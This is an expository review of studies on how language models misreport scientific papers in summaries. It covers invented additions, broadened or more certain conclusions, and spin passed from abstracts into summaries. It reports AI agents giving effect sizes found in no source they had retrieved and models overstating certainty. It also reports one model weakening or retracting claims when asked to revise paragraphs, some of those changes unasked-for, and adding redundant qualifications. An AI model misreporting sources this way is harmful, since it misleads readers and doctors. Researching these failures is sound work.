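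### GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2

Large language models changed the task of summarising as well as the quality of the writing. Many studies now ask them for plain-language summaries, which explain research to readers without specialist training. A good one may have to add wording that isn't in the paper. If a paper refers to "third molars", a summary that says "wisdom teeth" is more helpful, but a checker who rejects every addition would penalise it.

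Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FactPICO*, dealt with this by judging whether additions were correct. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca (a small model derived from an earlier Llama) each write plain-language summaries of 115 abstracts of randomised trials. Two fifth-year medical students checked the 345 summaries. They rated how each summary described the trial's population, treatment, comparator (whatever the treatment was compared with), outcomes and results, from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate). They also highlighted any added information and explained each rating in writing.

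| Model | Average rating (1 to 4) | Incorrect additions | Summaries with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.53 | 8 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 3.33 | 53 | 31.3% |
| Llama 2 | 3.00 | 57 | 38.3% |

Alpaca was the weakest writer of the three models, but it made the fewest errors because, like LongT5, it mostly deleted text from the abstract and left the rest unchanged. Its summaries were about as hard to read as the originals. GPT-4 and Llama 2 lowered the reading level by nearly three school grades, but made more errors in doing so.

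GPT-4's descriptions of treatments and outcomes averaged above 3.5, while its descriptions of populations averaged 3.12 and those of comparators 3.20. The ratings penalize omissions as well as errors, so a summary that never mentions the comparator gets a 1 even if everything in it is true. When the paper reports a trial, the difference between an omission and an error may not matter much to the reader. Working no better than a placebo is a very different result from working no better than the best existing drug, and the reader can't tell which one the trial found if the summary leaves out the comparator.

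The 31.3% figure also reflects judgements about more than factual accuracy. In one case, the abstract reported that morphine and steroid injections worked equally well for knee arthritis, and that morphine was "possibly a better option" because it had fewer side effects. GPT-4 added that if "granny or grandpa" had osteoarthritis pain, a morphine injection could help them better. The student marked this as incorrect and bad advice, but conceded that the information was technically true.

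Joseph and colleagues describe their results as less optimistic than earlier work, in which GPT-3 only occasionally introduced outright errors when simplifying trial abstracts. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), August, Lo and colleagues used GPT-3 on a wider range of science. They chose ten papers popular on the Reddit forum r/science, on subjects from public policy to nanotechnology. A science writer picked out the sentences in each paper that answered five questions, such as what the researchers found and what the limitations were. In July 2022 GPT-3 rewrote these passages at two levels of difficulty, making 120 short sections, including titles.

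One of the researchers checked all the sections and found unsupported content in 22. Nine sections contained incorrect additions, five reversed a finding, and three contained additions that were true. The paper doesn't explain the other five. For each of the 14 sections with incorrect information, the researcher found an acceptable replacement among at most six alternative outputs, which suggests that the errors came more from chance variation between attempts than from consistent misunderstandings. Still, a reader who sees only one output can't know that another attempt would have reversed the result.

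In May 2023 the team repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5 and found no factual errors. They suggest that the newer model may be the reason, but they had also changed the method. GPT-3 had received the selected passages together and could choose what to include, whereas GPT-3.5 received one sentence at a time, with instructions to explain every detail and remove nothing. That gives a model far less opportunity to confuse one finding with another, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the model and the method. A single checker, who was also choosing the texts for a later experiment, did the labelling both times.

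### Checks from 2026

Two studies from 2026 report results at opposite ends of the range, largely because their tasks differ. For *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 papers from four machine learning conferences and wanted a short list of the contributions each paper claims. They could extract the paper's own list in about a third of cases. For the rest, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote the list from the abstract and the last paragraph of the introduction.

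Two annotators who work in the field checked 50 of the generated lists, containing 223 items in all, against the papers. On average, they rated 91.7% of the items as supported and 8.3% as partially supported. Neither rated any item as unsupported, which Jang and colleagues call a hallucination rate of 0%.

That description is generous, because a strict rule would count a claim with an imprecise number as unsupported. The annotators disagreed only about whether an item was fully or partially supported, and Jang and colleagues attribute these cases to imprecise numbers. Finding no unsupported claims among 223 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. The task was also easy. Authors state their contributions prominently in the abstract and introduction, so the model only had to restate them, not find results in a table or decide what a set of experiments showed. Still, the result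 shows that even a small current model can restate a paper's main claims with few serious errors when given the relevant passage.

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), Jung, Diniz and colleagues set a far harder task. They turned the aims of Cochrane reviews into questions and had AI agents, language models that can search the web and read pages over many steps, answer each one in a paragraph. The main test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. In a setup the researchers call the clean room, software hid each review and anything published after it, so the agents had to work from earlier research.

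A language model then split each paragraph into single facts, and another labelled each fact as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. Two doctors labelled only 129 facts, with a third settling disagreements. The researchers used these labels to test the automatic judge. The doctors needed about six minutes per fact. At that pace, checking 268 paragraphs of 20 facts each would take one doctor more than 500 hours for every system tested.

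The researchers scored correctness, which they call precision, as follows:

precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

Recall is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions that the agent's paragraph also contains, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose a paragraph has 20 facts, of which the review supports ten and contradicts two. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If it also covers three of the ten facts in the reviewers' conclusions, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.36. The review contradicts only a tenth of the paragraph's facts, so an F1 of 0.36 doesn't mean that 64% of them are wrong.

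The table gives average scores. The last column comes from the clean room, while in the others the systems could find the review online.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in the clean room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.435 | 0.409 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.329 | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.311 | 0.222 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
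| OpenEvidence (a tool for clinicians) | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | Not tested |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | Not tested |

To check the scoring, the researchers submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as if an agent had written them, and these scored 0.95. Newer models score somewhat higher than those in the table. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 in the clean room, but no model exceeded 0.49 there on precision, recall or F1.

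Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the paragraphs contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. The rates for the consumer tools, which could have accessed the review, were 50.8% for OpenEvidence and 56.3% for Google AI Overview. Errors by the automatic judge may have inflated these figures. If it wrongly flagged just 2% of facts as contradictions, it would report at least one contradiction in a third of flawless paragraphs with 20 facts. Errors on that scale are quite possible, since the judge matched each doctor's labels about as often as the doctors matched each other's, roughly 70% of the time. Medical students also found that 8% of a sample of the questions didn't faithfully reflect the aims of the review.

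This study also differs from a check of summaries because, in the clean room, the agents were judged against the review but didn't use it as their source. A statement that the review doesn't support may come directly from a sound trial that the agent found elsewhere. The overall scores therefore measure agreement with Cochrane's reviewers, not faithfulness to what the agent read.

A smaller analysis by Jung and colleagues comes closer to measuring faithfulness. They examined 20 logs of what the agents had searched for, read and written. In 18 of them, the agent made errors when it combined its sources. Some agents presented evidence as firm when it was "very uncertain", and some gave effect sizes that weren't in any source they had retrieved. Poor searching or a poor choice of sources contributed in only six logs. Twenty logs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that agents can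 invent numbers even when they have retrieved relevant studies.

### The kinds of error

The table below collects real examples from these studies. Several fit more than one row.

| Kind of error | Source | Summary | System and study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | No retrieved source contained the effect size | Gives a specific effect size | AI agents, Jung and colleagues |
| Direction | Time spent on video games did not lead to more aggressive behaviour | More time on them "can lead to more aggressive behavior" | GPT-3, August and colleagues |
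| Population | The study aimed to find out whether raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats | "Raloxifene is a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones" | Llama 2, Joseph and colleagues |
| Comparator | Some participants received general advice on healthy eating, others personalised advice | Leaves out the group with general advice | GPT-4, Joseph and colleagues |
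| Lost condition | Patients received morphine or a steroid, each combined with the anaesthetic bupivacaine | Mentions only morphine and the steroid | An LLM, Joseph and colleagues |
| Causal wording | The same trial of dietary advice, in which some advice drew on a genetic test | Knowing about a risk gene "didn't make people eat healthier" | GPT-4, Joseph and colleagues |
| Certainty | Inhaled antibiotics "probably" improve lung function in cystic fibrosis | Inhaled antibiotics "are effective" against a lung infection in these patients | BART, Wallace and colleagues |
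| Invented finding | The study examined nuts in pregnancy and the child's neuropsychological development | Babies of women who ate nuts had fewer "health problems" | GPT-3, August and colleagues |
| Outside material credited to the paper | The text contains no such chart | "This chart shows the probation rates of the US population" | GPT-3, August and colleagues |

The raloxifene sentence makes three changes in 13 words. It presents the study's aim as a result, omits that the study was in rats, and generalizes about a medicine from a single experiment. It is plausible, so a reader without the abstract would have no reason to doubt it.

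The error in the dietary example is harder to spot. According to GPT-4's summary, the researchers told participants whether they had the risk gene, and those with the gene ate no more folate than those without it. The summary concludes that knowing about the gene made no difference. But both groups knew their result, so comparing them can't show the effect of knowing. That requires a comparison with the people who received only general advice, whom the summary leaves out, so its causal claim is unsupported. None of these studies labels causal wording separately, so their counts can't show how common this error is.

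Some errors are also more serious than others. The student who noticed the missing bupivacaine wrote that it didn't seem very important and rated the description as accurate. The antibiotics example calls for caution for a different reason, because the source column contains the reviewers' conclusion, while BART received only the trial abstracts.

### Why the reported rates differ

The headline figures from these studies look comparable because they are all percentages, but they count different things.

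| Study | Summariser | Checked against | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Best of four encoder-decoder systems | News article | One-sentence summary | 73% with unsupported content |
| Wallace and colleagues | BART, five versions | Reviewers' conclusions | Whole summary | 46% to 66% without moderate agreement |
| August and colleagues | GPT-3 | Selected passages of the paper | Section of a summary | 18% with unsupported content |
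| Joseph and colleagues | GPT-4 | Trial abstract and medical knowledge | Whole summary | 31% with an incorrect addition |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Paper | One listed contribution | 8% partially supported, none unsupported |
| Jung and colleagues | AI agents | Cochrane review | Whole paragraph | 45% to 84% with a contradiction |

An error rate can be several times higher when a study counts whole summaries instead of single claims. When Jang and colleagues rated each list of contributions by its worst item, 67% of the lists were fully supported, compared with 91.7% of the items. Probability accounts for the gap, because a list had about 4.5 items and, if errors occur independently, the share of lists without any is 0.917 to the power of 4.5, or 68%. At the same rate per claim, 18% of summaries with 20 claims would be free of errors. Long summaries therefore look worse than short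 ones whenever a study counts summaries with at least one error, even if each claim is equally reliable.

The same calculation suggests that GPT-3, with errors in 18% of sections, would have at least one error in about 70% of its six-part summaries. The best system in the news study had a similar rate, 73%, but its summaries were only one sentence long, so it made far more errors for the amount it wrote.

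Whether a detail counts as unsupported depends on which text the checkers use as the source. The researcher checked GPT-3's summaries against only the selected passages it was given, so a detail from elsewhere in the paper would have counted as unsupported. Qwen3-4B also worked from a small part of each paper, but the annotators could look for support in the rest, so they had no reason to mark down a correct guess.

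Studies also differ in how they combine their checkers' labels. If three people check a summary and each independently has an 80% chance of noticing a particular error, at least one will mark it 99% of the time, but all three will do so only 51% of the time. Maynez and colleagues counted an error only if all three checkers marked it. Joseph and colleagues counted an addition as incorrect if either student marked it, although only one student read most of the summaries. The medical students' labels were lenient in accepting correct explanations that the abstract didn't contain, which the news checkers would have highlighted, but strict in rejecting advice they considered unwise.

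Error rates also depend on the summariser, and this is clearest within a single study, where the texts, checkers and rules stay the same. On the same 115 abstracts, 7% of Alpaca's summaries contained an incorrect addition, compared with 38% of Llama 2's, though much of the difference came from copying. Comparisons across years are weaker evidence. GPT-3 had 14 sections with incorrect information and GPT-3.5 had none, which fits the general view that newer models make fewer errors, as does the absence of wholly unsupported items in Qwen3-4B's lists. But none of these studies had experts check, claim by claim, how a leading model from 2025 or 2026 summarised full papers one at a time, so the rate of unsupported claims in the summaries most people now read remains uncertain.

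## Counting conclusions that grow broader in the summary

A summary can make a study's conclusion broader without changing a number or inventing a result. Someone checking it line by line may accept the broader claim because it is often plausible and may even be true. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee looked only for this kind of change in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, published in April 2025. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the original texts.

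### What counted as broader

The models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full articles, producing 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles. Half of the abstracts came from four medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from four science journals, including *Nature*. All the full articles reported clinical studies.

Peters and Chin-Yee checked each text for three kinds of statement. The first was a generic statement, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%". Their example is "parental warmth is protective". The second was any other result in the present tense, which they counted because the past tense ties a finding to the people in the study. The third was a recommendation. They classified a text's conclusion as "generalised" if the text had at least one of these and "restricted" if it had none.

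The abstract of one trial concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

| Shift | How it applies to dulaglutide |
|---|---|
| Quantified to generic | A result for the participants in one trial becomes a claim about young people with type 2 diabetes in general |
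| Past to present tense | The drug "was superior" becomes the drug "is" effective |
| Description to recommendation | LLaMA 3.3 stopped short of this; an invented example is "Doctors should prescribe dulaglutide to young people with type 2 diabetes" |

The summary sentence also omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, but the coding does not count these omissions. The method can even miss a serious overgeneralisation. In the invented melatonin trial, the sentence "Participants on melatonin fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average than those on the placebo" would count as restricted because it is in the past tense, even though it extends the result to participants for whom the trial found no difference.

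Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication coded the texts using criteria registered in advance. A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of the texts separately. Agreement was high, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Peters and Chin-Yee report blinding only for the third coder, but tense is easy to recognise, so knowing the source probably made little difference.

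### Results for ten models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested up to three prompts on each model. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Their main measure, the overgeneralisation rate, is the percentage of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the percentage of original abstracts that already had one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them with the accuracy prompt, 80 of its summaries had one, so its rate is 60%. The table gives each model's rate on the medical abstracts.

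| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
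| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |

The rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 range from 26% to 73%, and those for the Claude models from −1% to 20%. Claude 2's rate is negative because 19 of its summaries had a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts.

Because the rate subtracts narrowed conclusions from broadened ones, a model can change conclusions in both directions and still have a rate near zero. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13. The subtraction makes little difference for models with high rates. ChatGPT-4o, for example, broadened 61 conclusions with the accuracy prompt and narrowed one.

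Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the abstracts did. Five is a safer count because the p-value for ChatGPT-4.5 is 0.047, above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they set to allow for multiple analyses.

Utrecht University's news item about the research, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reports as the main finding that LLMs produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from one model with one prompt on medical abstracts, and it measures how often the summary's wording was broader, which may or may not make it inaccurate. The headline also turns the study's past results into a present-tense claim.

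### Odds ratios

The other results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't:

odds = share with a generalised conclusion ÷ share without one

odds ratio = odds for one group ÷ odds for the other

The odds of a generalised conclusion are 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, for the medical abstracts and 80 ÷ 20, or 4, for ChatGPT-4o's summaries with the accuracy prompt. The odds ratio is therefore 16, although the share of texts with such a conclusion is only four times as large. Peters and Chin-Yee often describe an odds ratio as how many times "more likely" something is, which makes the differences sound larger than they are.

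The odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.90 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). An increase of that size would raise the share of summaries with generalised conclusions from 50% to about 66%. The systematic prompt made no significant difference.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the accuracy prompt's effect to that of telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they stress that this is untested. Length might be a simpler explanation. A summary counts as generalised if it states even one result in the present tense, so a prompt that led to longer summaries would raise the count, and their statistical analysis did not adjust for length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also didn't show the effect, as it generalised least with the accuracy prompt.

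Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, had a larger effect. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. If 50% of summaries had generalised conclusions at 0.7, about 19% would have them at 0. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommend a low temperature to users who can change it.

For the 100 full articles, they compared the LLM summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new studies for other experts. The human summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds of a summary containing generalised conclusions were 4.85 times as high for the LLMs as for *Journal Watch*, with a confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. If half of the human summaries had generalised conclusions, about 83% of the LLM summaries would.

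The odds ratio of 4.85 averages very different results from six sets of summaries, four of them from versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that *Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison. Press officers, who have more reason to promote a study, might generalise more than medical experts do.

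### Is broader wording an error?

Scientists themselves often use the present tense and generic statements. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 (54%) already had generalised conclusions. Only 20 of these were in the medical journals, where the past tense is customary, and the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from the science journals.

Subtracting the medical counts from the totals gives the four older models' results for the science journals with the simple prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 88 generalised conclusions, GPT-4 Turbo 91, LLaMA 2 83 and Claude 2 86, compared with 88 in the abstracts. The models generalised about as often as the authors did, but this doesn't show that the models were careful, because with 88 abstracts already generalised there was little room for an increase. The high rates all come from medical abstracts, the only ones on which Peters and Chin-Yee tested the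 newer models.

The rates also depend heavily on tense. A generic statement is in the present tense by definition, so any text containing one also contains a present-tense result. In the breakdown for the four older models, the number of broadened summaries equals the number of past-to-present shifts for every model and prompt. Those 1,600 summaries had 259 shifts of tense and 298 shifts to generic statements, but many of the generic shifts occurred where the abstract already had another present-tense result. Only 40 introduced a recommendation. A summary that only changes "reduced" to "reduces" therefore counts as much as the dulaglutide sentence.

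Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad statements can be justified and can make research easier to understand. They did not assess whether the evidence supported the broader claims in the summaries. They argue that a summary should still be judged against its source, because someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what the researchers concluded, and the researchers may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it.

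This is a good defence of the method as a test of faithfulness, but it doesn't show how many of the broader conclusions were false or would mislead a doctor. Specialists would have to compare each one with the evidence from the trial and from other research to find out. For example, "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" may be correct even if it is broader than the conclusion of any single trial.

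The finding that newer models did worse is also hard to interpret because Peters and Chin-Yee tested the older and newer models differently. They used the older models in early 2024, mostly through programming interfaces at a temperature of 0.7, and most of the newer ones in March 2025 through chat websites, which hide the temperature and other settings. They reply that they chose the websites to capture what ordinary users see, that the websites' results did not differ significantly from those at 0.7, and that repeated tests gave stable results.

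Two comparisons avoid most of this problem. The researchers used LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3 through programming interfaces at the same temperature, and the rate on medical abstracts rose from 31% with LLaMA 2 to 69% with LLaMA 3.3. For full articles, they used both ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o through the website. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.5 to 9 times as high in ChatGPT-4's summaries as in the articles, across three rounds, and 24 times as high in ChatGPT-4o's.

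So the increase is probably real for these two families, but it is not a general rule for newer models. ChatGPT-4.5 had a lower rate than ChatGPT-4o, none of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, and the study included no older DeepSeek model for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference tuning may have taught some models to favour broadly applicable answers, or that further training may have damaged earlier skills, but they tested neither idea.

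### How people and models read generic statements

Whether a change of tense matters depends partly on how readers interpret it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered study that asked 432 people to rate 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with a postgraduate or professional degree. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

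Every conclusion had three versions: a generic statement, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Each person saw only one version of each conclusion and rated on five-point scales how widely the finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to act on it, for instance by sharing it.

Across all groups, people rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generic ones for how widely the finding applied. The most common shift in the 2025 counts therefore slightly changes how people understand a result. People also rated past-tense statements slightly more credible, so researchers lose little by using them.

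The table shows how each group's ratings of generic statements differed from those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely the finding applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople read generic statements more broadly than the two groups of specialists did, and both models read them more broadly still. Putting a statement in the past tense also lowered the models' ratings less than laypeople's. Peters and colleagues suggest that LLMs may overuse generic statements in summaries because the models associate such statements with credible findings. If a model also treats "was effective" and "is effective" as nearly the same claim, it is less likely to preserve the difference.

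The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When the researchers asked how best to report a significant result of medium size, ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. But DeepSeek chose it only 4% of the time, even though it had rated generic statements as more widely applicable than any other group had. Ratings of single sentences may also be a poor guide to how a model writes, and the study is correlational. Some high ratings may have been reasonable, since DeepSeek often justified them by citing other research on the same question.

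### Tests with newer models

A direct repetition of the 2025 study with 2026 models is hard to find. The closest is *From 'May' to 'Is'*, a study of certainty by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026). They had five models paraphrase, simplify and summarise 500 abstracts from five disciplines. GPT-5.4 mini then matched each finding with its counterpart in the new text and judged which sounded more certain.

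| Model | Findings with changed certainty | Findings with raised certainty | Rises per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 15.0% | 11.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 21.0% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.8% | 22.7% | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4% | 15.8% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8% | 12.3% | 3.6 |

Certainty rose far more often than it fell for every model. This supports the general concern behind the 2025 study, although a claim can be broad without being certain, as in "Melatonin may help people with insomnia." The results do not support Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to choose Claude, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most one-sided errors.

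No human checked the scoring of these longer texts. Belem and colleagues validated a simpler version of the scoring on 240 pairs of sentences, using judgements from 129 people. The automatic judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical participant did. The participants agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, with an alpha of about 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between models mean little.

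In tests on single sentences, setting the temperature to 0 led to more change in certainty, mostly upwards. Instructions to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced the share of scientific paraphrases with raised certainty from 26.7% to 24.6%, and an explicit instruction to preserve certainty reduced it to 19.4%. Both the temperature result and the small benefit from the instruction against hallucination conflict with the 2025 findings, though the studies used different models, tasks and measures. Neither temperature 0 nor a general instruction to be accurate is therefore a dependable remedy.

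The latest GPT models can also understate findings. When Belem and colleagues asked the full GPT-5.4 model to rewrite scientific findings as news, certainty rose in 15.1% of cases and fell in 31.0%. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect when they asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. They used another LLM to track what happened to each claim. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%, compared with 15% and 0.2% for GPT-4o.

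GPT-6 Astra added almost no unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph, but many when asked to make it scientifically accurate. Two PhD students who compared a sample of its changes with the full papers agreed that 13 of 18 retractions were warranted and that one was unnecessary. They mostly found the added qualifications redundant.

A request for accuracy can thus make one model's claims bolder and another's more cautious. Liao and colleagues studied revision, so their rates don't carry over to summaries. But a summary that replaced an author's conclusion with a denial of it would misreport the paper, even if the denial was better science. The 2025 coding would record a more cautious conclusion as restricted or miss the change.

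### Faithful summaries of misleading abstracts

A faithful summary repeats any exaggeration in the abstract. Researchers call it spin when authors make a treatment look better than their results justify, for example by emphasising a secondary outcome after the main one showed no significant benefit. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials, mostly as optimistic language, such as "encouraging" for nonsignificant results. Counts vary because, as *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out, spin can be hard to distinguish from a balanced account.

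Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether LLMs pass on spin. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that presented the treatment favourably even though the main outcome was not statistically significant. Researchers in an earlier project had written a neutral version of each abstract.

One trial compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer in 400 patients and found no significant difference in the time until the disease progressed. The original abstract nevertheless concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B, with results "slightly favoring" A. The neutral version of the abstract concluded that A was not more effective. A summary that says A works at least as well as B would pass a check against the original abstract, even though failing to find a significant difference does not show that A is at least as good.

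Yun and colleagues had 22 LLMs, all from before 2025, explain the original and neutral versions of every abstract in language a fifth grader could understand. Three of the models then read only these summaries and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Summaries of the original abstracts scored higher than summaries of the neutral ones by 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points, depending on the rating model.

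In one pair, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised the original and neutral versions of a leukaemia trial's abstract. For the original, it wrote that the treatment had not really changed how long children lived, but also that girls did better than boys and that the treatment was "a good thing for survival". For the neutral version, it wrote that the treatment "wasn't better than the regular medicine".

These gaps probably overstate the effect on human readers. When LLMs rated the abstracts directly, spin raised their average score by 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the human experts in the earlier project. The models that rated the summaries may have been similarly oversensitive, and no laypeople read the summaries. In another test, on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, the gaps for the summaries were smaller, from 0.80 to 1.70 points, but GPT-4o had written the neutral versions in that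 test.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that spin carries over into summaries. It doesn't show that the models made the spin worse, a question Yun and colleagues leave open. Even a faithful summariser should produce some of the gap, because the two versions reach different conclusions and some neutral versions include results that the originals left out.

Models can often detect spin when prompted to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the cancer abstracts, although the average for all 22 models was 67%. When models were prompted to determine whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average effect of spin on the rating fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Yun and colleagues did not test whether this step also improves summaries.

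The wording of abstracts is also changing. Jang and colleagues found that the rate of hedging words in machine learning abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after LLMs came into use. They consider this consistent with authors' use of LLMs, though other causes are possible. If abstracts become bolder, comparing summaries with them will reveal fewer overgeneralisations even when the summarisers have not improved.

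## Comparisons with human writers and reports from tools in use

People also misreport research when they summarise it, so a model's error rate means little without a human error rate on the same task. To get one, researchers ask readers to rate summaries by people and models without telling them who wrote each one. In some of these studies, readers rated the models' summaries higher, and a few researchers have concluded that summarising is a solved problem.

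### The case that models have caught up

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) set out the case that LLMs summarize at least as well as people, then dispute it. They trace this view mainly to *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, a 2023 paper by Xiao Pu, Mingqi Gao and Xiaojun Wan, whose raters preferred LLM summaries to human ones. In a 2024 study of news, LLM summaries did about as well as new ones written by professional freelancers. LLM summaries also did better than human ones when other researchers had LLMs judge them or checked them against their sources.

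Models do well in checks against the source, but many of the human reference summaries they are compared with, such as the journalists' introductions in the BBC collection, do badly. A model that stays close to the article will beat these summaries without being especially careful.

Liu and colleagues object that such checks treat a writer's correct background knowledge as an error, and that LLM judges tend to favour their own text. They also suspect that readers who give a single overall preference are partly rewarding smooth prose. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that suspicion. In the study, 69 readers with a background in machine learning saw three versions of research abstracts: the original, an edit of it by a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), and one the same model wrote from the full paper. The readers could not reliably tell the versions apart.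 They rated the edited versions highest and the fully generated ones lowest on qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. None of the questions asked whether the abstract matched the paper, so a wrong number in polished prose would not necessarily have lowered the ratings.

### People against five models from 2026

Liu and colleagues compared human-written summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The documents came from five collections, which included Chinese novels, news and European Union laws as well as research. For 1,820 of the documents, three annotators saw the source with six summaries in random order, five by models and one by a person. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked all six. To qualify, annotators had to score test summaries much as experts did, and 167 of 787 candidates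 passed.

The annotators ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the model. The scores were closer. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than human ones on coherence.

Two of the collections concern research. SciNews pairs papers with news articles for general readers. VISTA pairs recorded conference talks about AI with the abstracts of the papers presented. Separate human ratings for these collections come from a smaller experiment on 24 documents from each. To rule out that the models had been trained on the human texts, the researchers also paid people to write new summaries. These writers received the same instructions as the models, had up to two hours per document, and could not use AI. The table gives the human score minus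 the average score of the five models.

| Quality | SciNews, original text | SciNews, new text | VISTA, original text | VISTA, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | +0.34 | +0.43 | +0.35 | +0.39 |
| Faithfulness | +0.37 | +0.45 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Coherence | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Conciseness | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The new texts give the fairer comparison because the original VISTA abstracts came from people who had written the whole paper, whereas the models received only the talk and its transcript. The new writers lacked that advantage and still did better than the models on faithfulness. However, with 24 documents per collection, the small differences between the original and new texts could easily be due to chance.

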